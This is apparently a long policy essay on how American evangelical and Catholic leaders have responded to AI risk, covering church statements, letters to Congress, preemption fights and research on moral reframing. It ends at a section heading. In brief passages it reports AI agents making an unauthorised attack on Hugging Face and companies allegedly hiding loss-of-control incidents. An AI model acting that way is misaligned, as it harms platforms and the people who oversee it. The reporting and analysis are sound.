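Many Christians see AI as a gift they should use. Translators are applying it to the Bible, and Baggot himself advises Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholicism at hours when no priest is available. *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026) asks how Christians can capture the technology for the glory of God and the spread of the gospel. In Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, Steele Billings says Christians must take part in AI rather than just watch. Billings has a business interest in this view, since he is president of Gloo AI, which sells technology to churches. Still, someone can use AI to translate scripture and consistently oppose building systems that nobody can control.

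God's sovereignty gives believers a reason not to panic about AI. The Christian Post article responds to talk of an AI apocalypse by saying that Jesus Christ, not AI, will have the final word over humanity. Some Christians go further and infer that AI cannot wipe out humanity, because scripture promises that people will be here when Christ returns. That inference is reasonable for someone who reads the Bible that way, but it covers only extinction. An AI system could kill millions of people, or take power from everyone, without contradicting that promise. Believers in God's sovereignty have lived through plagues and world wars, and most of them still take precautions against everyday dangers.

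Others fit AI into their beliefs about the end of the world. *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal report (Higgins, 2026), describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". He said that in about fifty years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

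Such preaching makes people take AI seriously, but it does not clearly lead to a policy, because a law may look useless to people who believe the Bible foretells disaster. Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people predict doom, the more others conclude that "the preacher must have been right". News of a dangerous AI system could then strengthen a congregation's faith without prompting anyone to write to a senator.

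Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, uses prophecy about the end times to argue against restraining technology. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christians expect before Christ's return, might come to power by exploiting fear of technology. In his account, frightened people would want someone to stop dangerous science everywhere, only a world government could do that, and such a government would be the tyranny that Revelation describes. Thiel likes to cite Paul's warning that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety".

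Andrea Sparks, who campaigns against online child exploitation in Texas, told Chow that Thiel's remarks "blew my mind". She replied that the commandments are to love God and one another, and that AI companions lead people away from both.

Thiel makes a serious point that does not depend on Revelation. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence could abuse its power. But this objection to world government hardly applies to a Texas law on chatbots or a federal test for new models. It is also a problem for Thiel's own side, since a company or state that controlled a superintelligence could become a tyrant too.

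Some Christians doubt the danger for reasons that have little to do with religion. Gavin Merrifield, who leads the British group Christians in Science, told Evangelicals Now he was "a little cynical" about AI companies calling for caution just as their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt, another British Christian researcher, thought talk of extinction was overblown but had little doubt that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts, a biophysicist, raised a religious objection, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism, the view that only physical things exist. But engineers do not need to settle what a mind is in order to build a machine that outperforms the human mind.

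### The Southern Baptist statements

Southern Baptists wrote about AI early. In April 2019 their policy agency, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. Moore was then the agency's president. The statement's twelve articles, on subjects including medicine, sex, work, privacy and war, are mostly lists of things to affirm and deny. It denies that people can hand moral responsibility in war to a machine, and that growing wealth would justify lives of pure leisure.

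Two of the articles bear on loss of control, though neither uses the term. One says that people should never give AI, however advanced, the authority to govern that God gave to humans alone. The last article accepts that AI will far surpass many human abilities, but says Christians do not fear the future because nothing people make can thwart God's plan or replace them as bearers of his image. The first article gives a reason to keep humans in charge, but the last could reassure readers that humans will stay in charge anyway.

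In June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular, the Southern Baptists' annual meeting passed a resolution called *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It calls on civic, business and government leaders to develop, use and regulate AI with great care, and on church members to use it honestly, but it proposes no law. Such resolutions express the delegates' opinion and do not bind any congregation.

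The denomination's latest statement, Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), addresses government even less. Pastors, professors and agency heads met in April 2026 at the Tennessee offices of Lifeway, the Southern Baptist publisher, and issued the statement in June. Jason Thacker, who had also led the work on the 2019 principles, was the principal drafter, and the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported it.

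The Brentwood Statement tells ministers to be open with their churches about any use of AI, to check what it produces, and to avoid uploading people's private information. It also tells them not to pass off a machine's work as their own or let AI replace counselling and personal discipleship. It asks nothing of Congress or AI companies. It says of the wider future that God controls all things, including the development of AI, and that "nothing will be created that surprises Him".

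The guide leaves out national policy, which is reasonable for a guide to ministry, and it is meant to build on the texts of 2019 and 2023. But those texts are short and general, and both predate the AI agents that alarmed people in 2026. A Southern Baptist senator who looked to the denomination for advice on testing advanced models would find very little.

### The 2025 letter to Trump

In May 2025, two evangelical ministers wrote an open letter to Trump that was the first well-known appeal from religious conservatives about losing control of AI. Samuel Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration. Johnnie Moore (a different man from Russell Moore) runs a public relations firm and sat on Trump's evangelical board during the 2016 campaign.

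They wanted the country to move fast on AI tools that treat illness and meet other practical needs, but opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also said that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which nobody needs to work.

The ministers' request was much milder than this warning. They asked Trump to consider setting up an ethical council to discuss what AI should do as well as what it can do. They flattered him as the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and insisted that America must win the AI race, though not at any cost. Trump's AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, was warning that regulation would make America lose its lead over China, so the ministers may have thought the White House would not listen to a stronger request. But if the race is to build AI that outperforms human experts at every task, winning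 it could mean building the machines they had warned against, and they did not explain how America could win without building them.

Representatives of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, shared the letter with journalists, according to Perrigo. He saw this as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups. Perrigo does not suggest that the institute wrote the letter, and Rodriguez and Moore had their own standing with Trump.

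The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, made a much stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The statement is a single sentence and makes no religious argument, which is probably why so many different people signed it.

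### Pope Leo's influence

Pope Leo XIV put AI near the centre of his papacy from the beginning. His name, chosen in May 2025, refers to Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. The following month, American bishops sent Congress recommendations on AI. Michael Toscano, a Catholic who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Chow that Leo had made it clear the church should be speaking about AI and how people use it.

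Leo has influenced some Protestants as well. His first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared in May 2026. In *All Christians Should Listen to Pope Leo on AI*, Russell Moore (2026) called it a protest that "this Protestant can gladly join" against the utopia that tech executives offer. Moore writes that Leo treats the speed of AI development as a technical and economic matter and also as a spiritual test that makes people ask what it means to be human. This concern is broader than loss of control, and someone could share it while worrying mainly about jobs or friendships.

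Luke Nicastro (2026) wrote in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that the need for a political response was becoming more urgent. The article appeared in The American Conservative, a magazine often critical of big business, and the editors filed it under Leo's name. Charles Camosy (2026), a Catholic moral theologian, is less hostile to the industry in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*. He acknowledges that transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend human nature, has a foothold in Silicon Valley, but he thinks many people at AI companies share the church's view of humanity.

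It is harder to say how many other conservatives follow Leo. He has criticised Trump's treatment of migrants, which gives some of them a reason to ignore him. In November 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen posted a meme that seemed to mock one of the pope's comments on AI, which probably helped convince ordinary Catholics that the industry held them in contempt.

### State laws and the preemption fight

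Religious groups' clearest political success on AI has been helping to stop preemption, a federal law that would block states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress put such a measure into a large budget bill. The National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith leaders in opposing it, objecting in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* that states would lose the power to protect people just as AI was entering schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes.

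The letter they signed came from the Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025), whose members included an imam. The letter also opposed cutting off broadband money to states that kept their AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups had also fought the ban, so nobody can say how many of those votes the churches won.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill. On November 24 a group that Chow counts as 43 faith leaders sent Congress a second letter, which reused much of the first. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published it. The signatories asked Congress to reject preemption in the defence bill or any other. They also said they would support a strong federal law that did four things:

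- protect children from predatory digital environments;
- protect people from AI-made sexual images of them that they had not agreed to;
- defend workers against secretive and exploitative decisions by algorithms;
- leave states free to try out policies of their own.

The signatories wrote that the call before Congress was "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos", and that they neither feared nor worshipped AI. They argued for state power as much on constitutional grounds as on religious ones, saying the founders wanted the federal government to share power with the states, which is an old conservative principle. The letter does not address loss of control over AI.

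Most of the signatories were not obviously conservative. Nineteen were rabbis, and others were Latter-day Saints or worked on Buddhism and AI. The clearest religious conservatives were Toscano and two leaders of Liberty Counsel, including its founder, Mat Staver. Liberty Counsel is an evangelical legal group known for fighting abortion and gay marriage. Walter Kim signed as president of the National Association of Evangelicals, whose members hold a wider range of political views.

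Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, but in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

AI safety groups wanted to save state laws that address catastrophic risk. California had just required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and New York was about to adopt a similar law. A federal ban on state AI laws could have blocked both, as well as state laws on chatbots and fake images. By opposing the ban, the faith leaders therefore also protected rules on catastrophic risk, though they did not mention that risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation promoted their letter alongside polling by Toscano's institute. The group's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told Chow that some members of Congress, "especially on the right, are really guided by their faith".

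### The Faith Family Technology network and Hawley's bill

Much of this work took place through the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders. Toscano leads it with Brad Littlejohn, a Protestant scholar. According to Chow, its members wrote and circulated letters against preemption and talked privately with the team behind Bannon's programme *War Room*, which was opposing preemption from the right.

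A working group from the network also helped shape the final text of the GUARD Act, a bill on AI companions. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and an evangelical, introduced it in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. As introduced, the bill would require companies to verify their users' ages and bar them from offering AI companions to minors. Chatbots would have to say repeatedly that they are not human. A company could face criminal penalties if it knowingly offered minors a chatbot that drew them into sexual conversations or encouraged suicide. Separately, the National Association of Evangelicals joined a coalition that urged the House to rein in chatbots.

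These measures would not directly address loss of control, since a company could obey all of them and still train a superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal had addressed that risk a month earlier in another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to government testing, including for loss of control, before releasing them. Chow credits the network with influencing the bill on AI companions but does not mention the testing bill.

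Littlejohn thinks conservative Christians are realising that they disagree with the Trump administration's wish to speed up AI. He told Chow that they had cared most about Trump's fight against online censorship and had not seen that "the really big battle was coming over AI". John Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues more bitterly that big technology companies control Trump's second-term coalition and have deceived social conservatives.

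### Autonomous weapons

In April 2026, twenty faith leaders wrote to the senior members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees about weapons that use AI to select and attack targets. The Pentagon had recently clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The faith leaders wrote that all the great faiths regard killing as "a grave and solemn act", and that people must never delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

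The faith leaders asked Congress for clear, enforceable rules that keep humans in control of lethal force. Existing Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Axios reported that the leaders objected that this was ill-defined and that the defence secretary could change it at any time without Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped again by publicising the letter. Its announcement, *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco), describes the leaders as a diverse, cross-faith group, so the letter is weak evidence of what conservatives in particular think.

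Objections to AI weapons overlap with worries about loss of control more than objections to chatbots do, because a rule that a human must approve each strike would also limit what a malfunctioning system could do. But the leaders would object on moral grounds to a machine deciding to kill, even if it killed exactly the people its commander wanted dead, whereas someone worried about loss of control would object most to a weapon that its commander could not call back.

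### Testing models and losing control of them

The strongest demands about dangerous AI models have come from coalitions in which religious conservatives are a minority. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. According to Axios, most White House officials wanted light regulation, and even those who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

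The organiser was Humans First, a conservative group. Its letter compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that models could soon help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. These dangers come more from misuse than from loss of control, but pre-release tests could check for both.

Axios named three signatories, and none of them is mainly a religious leader. Bannon is a Catholic, but he has talked to his audience mostly about job losses. Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser are activists who came up through the Tea Party. The passages Axios quoted appeal to national security and "America First" and attack "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public. The letter is more populist than religious, though a churchgoer could easily agree with everything in those passages.

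Religious conservatives had already joined a broader alliance in March. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, an evangelical group that Johnnie Moore heads. The other endorsers include trade unions, Progressive Democrats of America, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

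The Institute for Family Studies went further that autumn. Evangelicals Now reported that in July a swarm of AI agents made an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early September a leading researcher at Anthropic estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down. On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

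Of the appeals that a conservative family group has signed, the one published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) deals most directly with loss of control. The signatories accused AI companies of hiding loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They asked for binding safety standards set by government rather than companies, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted independent audits of advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. They mentioned child safety only as one of several other subjects that deserved attention.

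The institute signed alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and other AI safety groups, as well as consumer organisations and liberal groups such as Public Citizen. No church or denomination signed, and the letter contains no religious argument, so it is not a statement of evangelical or Catholic opinion. But the institute, which had worked on chatbots and family life, was willing by September 2026 to sign a warning about human extinction.

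### Preachers and commentators in the autumn of 2026

The same events brought the risk of losing control of AI to the attention of Christian audiences who seldom read letters to Congress. On September 14, CBN News, part of the television network Pat Robertson founded, reported that AI executives agreed the technology was developing dangerously fast (*'Gambling with Our Lives'*, 2026). In *Experts* (2026), Gina Christian reported for the Catholic service OSV News that two Catholic specialists on AI thought the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding.

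In February 2026, Russell Moore pointed out in *Moore to the Point 2-18-2026* that Amodei's warnings came from an optimist who still believed in the promise of AI, not from a known sceptic of technology. By September of that year, he was asking in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control.

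As his title suggests, Moore thinks Christians who dislike these executives should still consider whether their warnings are right. That is a useful reply to the scientists in Evangelicals Now and many others who suspect the warnings are a sales pitch. But Moore has limited influence on the right. He opposed Trump in 2016 and left the Southern Baptist Convention in 2021 after long disputes with its leaders.

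In an October report, Higgins described pastors as a new political risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some Americans were already angry about data centres and surveillance cameras in their towns, and one person told Higgins that churches are good at helping people speak up for their communities. A church that organises against a data centre may slow the industry a little, but its members' complaints are local and concrete, and they may have no opinion on how companies should test their models.

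AI companies have started to court religious leaders. According to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026), executives are asking for their advice and admit that laboratories alone cannot answer moral questions. Some conservatives are unimpressed. The Patriot Post's *Who Will Write the Theology of the AI Age?* (December 2, 2026) argues that Christians do not need Silicon Valley to write them a theology, because God has already given them his word. There is also a practical reason for caution, since a priest or pastor's advice on how an AI should behave may improve the product but gives nobody outside the company the power to stop it.

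## Whether moral and religious messages change conservative opinion

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds. Colson did something similar when he presented restitution to conservatives as a punishment that offenders deserve rather than as leniency. Psychologists have tested the technique since about 2010, mostly with messages about the environment. The first results were striking, but larger tests have found smaller effects, which are often no bigger among conservatives than among liberals.

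### Moral foundations and the first experiments

The technique draws on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed in the 2000s. They sort moral concerns into five groups: care for people who might be harmed, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity, violations of which tend to disgust people. In their surveys, liberals gave more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity, which researchers call the "binding" foundations.

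On this theory, campaigners fail to persuade conservatives when they talk only about harm. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) had coders rate 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, and harm was the most common moral theme in both. They then tested an argument about purity on 308 volunteers recruited through Craigslist. One group read about the destruction of nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. Another read about how contaminated the environment had become and how people could purify it, with a picture of someone drinking dirty water. For comparison, a third group read a history of neckties.

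Among the more conservative participants, the purity article produced attitudes to the environment 0.60 points more favourable than the harm article did, and 0.39 points more favourable than the necktie article did. Liberals and conservatives who read the purity article no longer differed significantly in those attitudes, though they still differed on whether global warming was real. Conservatives who read it also supported environmental laws more than those who read the necktie article, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

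On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), the average volunteer scored 3.06. The results for "more conservative" people are estimates for someone one standard deviation above that average, at about 4.4. That person is barely right of centre and probably well to the left of most Southern Baptist congregations.

Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, first tested whether people reframe arguments without help. They asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance of a $50 bonus. Only 9 per cent appealed to a distinctively conservative value, and 34 per cent contradicted one, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Similarly, only 8 per cent of conservatives appealed to a liberal value when they tried to persuade liberals to support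 making English the official language. People seem to be bad at reframing arguments even when they could win money for it, which supports the prison reform funders' decision to let insiders write the message.

The researchers then wrote reframed arguments themselves and compared them with the usual ones.

| Policy | People | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Gain among the target group, on a five-point scale |
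|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | 258 | Health care is a right | Uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives, 0.38 |
| High military spending | 306 | The military makes the nation great | The military helps poor people rise | Liberals, 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | 261 | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Gay couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Conservatives, 0.58 |

These are large gains for a single short article, but the estimates are imprecise. In the marriage experiment, conservatives who read the patriotic argument were 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about the history of skiing instead. The margin of error runs from 0.02 to 1.02, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

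*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, published in 2025, also questions the theory. Conservatives care more about loyalty and purity than liberals do, but they endorse all five foundations about equally. The early experiments were not designed to show whether conservatives would respond to a good argument about care or fairness as well.

### Replications and large comparisons

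Several attempts to repeat these findings have failed. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) found that an appeal to patriotism and civic duty narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on conservation. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the work in two preregistered studies, and appeals to conservative values did not close the gap in either.

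Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, gave 705 American adults one of four short messages. Three appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, and the fourth simply asked people to protect the environment. None of the moral messages made conservatives more willing than the plain one did to save energy, recycle or ask for more information. The test was less forceful than the early ones, because the messages were only a few sentences long and about half of the participants were liberals. It also compared the moral messages with a plain request to protect nature, which is harder to outperform than the article about neckties used in earlier work.

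In *Green and Good?*, an experiment with 715 adults, matching a climate message to the moral foundations a reader cared about did not increase support for climate policy, though a mismatch made readers think the message was less effective. Results on other subjects are mixed too. The second experiment in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, about the 2016 presidential election, found differences in the expected direction, but most of the main tests were not statistically significant.

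The best evidence comes from megastudies, which test many messages at once on a large sample with the same questions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* compared ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. A message about the purity of American land was one of the more effective ones, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study. Another summary puts the message's effect on concern about climate change at about 2.5 points, the largest of the ten.

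But Republicans and Democrats responded to most of the messages in much the same way. This is a bigger problem for the theory than for campaigners. A purity message may still be worth using, but apparently because it works fairly well on everyone, not because it has a special effect on conservatives. None of the ten messages persuaded people to give more money to an environmental cause.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) is more encouraging on that last point. It tested 17 approaches on 31,324 people, and an appeal to purity and sanctity was again among the most effective. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), that appeal also moved Republicans to financial action, such as donating or committing to divest. The larger sample made small effects easier to detect, but with 17 approaches and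 several outcomes, a few good results for one party would appear by chance, so the Republican result needs to be replicated. The most reliable approach was to tell people that collective action had worked before and that taking part would make them feel good and connected to others.

The replications may have been disappointing partly because researchers guessed wrong about what conservatives value. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people what they valued. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, care and compassion was the top value for most conservatives, as it was for most liberals. Messages that matched a person's own top value helped a little, but those based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

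*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when people discussed the defence budget with a chatbot. About a third of conservatives resisted a chatbot that argued for cuts and held firmly to their original position. This evidence is weaker because 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish the study.

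If Reinero and colleagues are right, campaigners on AI do not need a special vocabulary for conservatives. Calls to protect children from chatbots appeal to the value of care, and conservative legislators have readily taken them up. A message about purity or the sanctity of human nature might be less persuasive to a churchgoer who mainly worries about a lonely grandson.

### Religious reasons and religious messengers

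Appeals to purity are different from religious appeals. Severson and Coleman, of Florida State University, tested both secular and religious moral arguments for climate policy. Climate Access reports that the secular argument raised support overall, but neither kind narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives. Arguments about science and economic fairness did more to narrow it.

Social scientists have run dozens of experiments on religious messages about politics, in several countries and on subjects from immigration to foreign aid. Religious messages moved opinion by an average of 1.1 points on a 100-point scale in 36 comparisons with no message or an unrelated one, a difference small enough to be chance. In 14 comparisons with secular messages of similar content, the religious versions moved opinion 0.9 points more, which could also be chance. Endorsements by religious leaders moved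 opinion by an average of about one point in eight tests.

In the pooled data, religious people were no more responsive to the messages than anyone else, and the devout were no more responsive than the less devout. This surprising result counts against the idea that faith makes a message more persuasive to believers. The averages hide wide differences, since individual results ranged from a 14-point loss to a 31-point gain, and some of the largest gains came from Egypt, Nigeria and India. Messages that resembled real sermons or broadcasts seemed to work better than artificial ones, but the researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the results and did not have much confidence in it.

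A few experiments with American evangelicals have been more promising. In 2018 the political scientist Michele Margolis published a test of messages from the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition of evangelical leaders who wanted Congress to give unauthorised immigrants a path to legal status. Evangelicals who received the leaders' message became more supportive of reform, even though many Republican politicians opposed it. Religious campaigners on AI would need a similar effect, because their position may also conflict with a Republican president's.

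In an experiment published in 2010, Paul Djupe and Gregory Gwiasda had evangelicals read about an evangelical leader who was concerned about the environment. His appeal was more persuasive when they also learned how he had reached his view than when they knew only that he shared their faith. The finding fits the history of prison reform, in which Colson and Nolan always explained how they had come to change their minds.

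Webb and Hayhoe reported in 2017 on a lecture that Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and an evangelical, gave at an evangelical college in New York State. She gave religious reasons for caring about the climate as well as the science. Students were more convinced afterwards that the climate was changing and that people were responsible. A lecture gives a speaker far more time than a paragraph in an online survey, and the audience had reason to trust her. But comparing answers before and after the lecture cannot separate the effects of the religious reasons, the science and the speaker's charm, and students may have known which answers the organisers hoped for.

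These three studies tested evangelical speakers on evangelical audiences, which may explain why their results look better than average. Researchers and journals also favor positive results, which may be another reason. A trusted pastor's message can probably move a congregation somewhat, but the evidence does not justify expecting much from adding Bible verses to an ordinary policy argument.

### Belief in the end times

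Some religious beliefs reduce concern about distant dangers. In a 2013 article, David Barker and David Bearce used a 2007 national survey to study Americans who believe in the Second Coming, the return of Christ at the end of history. They reasoned that people who expect the world to end anyway have less reason to make sacrifices now for later generations. They found that this belief lowered the probability of strongly supporting government action on global warming by about 12 per cent, after controlling for party, ideology and other differences.

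The result is a correlation, and believers in the Second Coming may differ from other Americans in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they trust scientists. It also does not describe every believer, since many Christians who expect Christ's return save for their children's education.

The argument about time applies less well to AI. The worst harms of climate change will fall on people not yet born, whereas some AI researchers expect superintelligence within a few years. Someone who thinks history will end this century still has reason to worry about a danger only a few years away. Fatalism about disasters foretold in scripture could matter more, because it would apply however near the danger was, but Barker and Bearce did not test that separately.

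### What religious Americans tell pollsters about AI

Many believers are already uneasy about AI, but polls seldom show what they fear. Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2026, is based on a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Protestants who attend church at least once a month. Sixty-one per cent agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", half of them strongly.

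Lifeway counted people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements about the authority of the Bible, the importance of sharing the faith, Christ's death as the only payment for sin, and salvation through Christ alone. Among these people, 67 per cent were concerned, compared with 55 per cent of other churchgoers. They were also less likely to see nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare sermons (40 per cent, compared with 49 per cent).

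Lifeway's figures show that AI already matters to evangelicals, but the worry they measure is about the church. A person might fear that AI will write shallow sermons, spread false doctrine or replace the pastor's advice, and never have thought about an AI system that people could not switch off. Someone else might worry about what AI will do to the power grid but not to the church. The figures therefore cannot be counted as support for testing advanced models.

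Lifeway also asked whether people would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI. Forty-two per cent said yes and 43 per cent said no. Interest was lowest among older people. Only a third of those aged 65 and over would value such a sermon, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 30 to 49.

Barna Group's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* covers attitudes to AI more broadly. In a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults, 57 per cent of practising Christians agreed that AI is a threat, the same share as among all adults, and 66 per cent said it was improving their own lives, 13 points above the national figure. In a separate survey of 442 Protestant pastors in December, 72 per cent called AI a threat.

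Barna did not say what AI might threaten, so the answers could refer to jobs, children, truth or human survival. Barna produced the research with the church technology company Gloo, though the results do little to promote the company. The gap between pastors and other Christians resembles the one on prison reform, where leaders also seem to have moved further than their congregations. It may mean that pastors are ready to lead on AI, or that they see AI as a rival for their own work.

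Views differed more by age than by faith. Barna combined two questions, on whether AI is a threat and whether it creates more problems than it solves, and classed 38 per cent of Generation Z but only 6 per cent of baby boomers as seeing high risk. Older people vote more reliably and make up a large share of conservative congregations, so the most influential religious voters may also be among the least worried.

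*Americans' Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), an article in the Family Research Council's news outlet, The Washington Stand, reports a Pew poll in which only 16 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society. More than 60 per cent in every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, as did 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men. The article gives no figures by religion. Robert Maginnis, a national security specialist at the council, told readers that women's doubts were "not fear" but "prudence", a small example of moral reframing by a messenger conservatives know.

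Lifeway and Barna both polled before the AI incidents and warnings of 2026, so concern among believers has probably grown since. It would be more useful for pollsters to ask how worried people are about a specific danger, such as humans losing control of advanced AI, and to report the answers of evangelicals and Catholics separately.

### Moral messages about AI and other new technology

Experiments on technology give some guidance about how conservatives might respond to warnings. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tested whether moral arguments could make people more favourable to AI in health care. Changing the moral argument shifted liberals' support but not that of conservatives, who were warier of AI to begin with. A campaigner who wants limits on AI would be working with that wariness, whereas the environmental messages had to overcome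 conservatives' existing views. The experiment does not show whether a moral argument would strengthen the wariness or turn it into support for a law.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments on arguments that more closely resemble a warning about technology. In total, 4,756 American adults read arguments against surveillance technology for fighting crime and against algorithms that help employers choose whom to hire. Arguments with and without moral content both persuaded people, but the moral ones made them more likely to see the issue as one of right and wrong. People who see an issue that way may be less willing to compromise.

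That would be a drawback for AI policy. A voter who comes to see superintelligence as a sin may campaign harder against it, but might also reject a bill that requires testing because the bill lets companies keep building it. Colson's allies passed several of their laws by accepting only part of what they wanted.

None of these experiments used a religious message, and none concerned loss of control over AI. Researchers could test such a message directly and fairly cheaply by giving a large sample of churchgoers the same warning about advanced AI from a pastor, a scientist or an anonymous writer, with and without religious reasons. They could then ask participants their views on specific laws immediately and again a month later.

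### From a survey answer to a vote in Congress

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the message. Such effects usually fade as people forget the argument or hear others. One exception is an experiment by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty, which Feinberg and Willer cite. Appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effect lasted 14 weeks. But recycling is a habit that people can repeat every week with little effort, and hardly anyone in their party tells them to stop.

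Participants in an experiment read one argument on its own, but outside the experiment political messages compete. A conservative who hears a sermon on the dangers of AI may hear on the drive home that regulation would let China win. As with mandatory sentencing, the same people can find both sides convincing, so someone who agrees with a pastor's warning about AI might also agree with the president's case against regulating it.

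Even a lasting change in opinion may not influence a legislator. If support for testing AI models rises from 60 to 62 per cent in a district, the representative has no new reason to act, because a majority already supported testing. Legislators pay more attention to voters who would turn against them over the issue, especially those who vote in primaries. They also listen to donors and party leaders, who have not been shown the messages tested in surveys.

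Legislators sometimes respond when they learn what their own voters think. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters in New Mexico about a state spending proposal and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The proposal was unfamiliar and few members had a firm position on it, so the same information would probably matter less once a party has taken a position on an issue.

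On immigration, a persuasive religious message was not enough to change the law. The evangelical leaders whose message Margolis tested had advertised on Christian radio and lobbied Congress. The Senate passed a reform bill in June 2013 by 68 votes to 32, but Republican leaders in the House never allowed a vote on it. A year later Eric Cantor, the second most senior Republican in the House, lost a primary to a challenger who accused him of favouring amnesty. Other Republicans could see that they risked losing their seats to voters who opposed reform, but not to evangelicals who had warmed to it.

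## Whether the criminal justice path can be followed on AI risk

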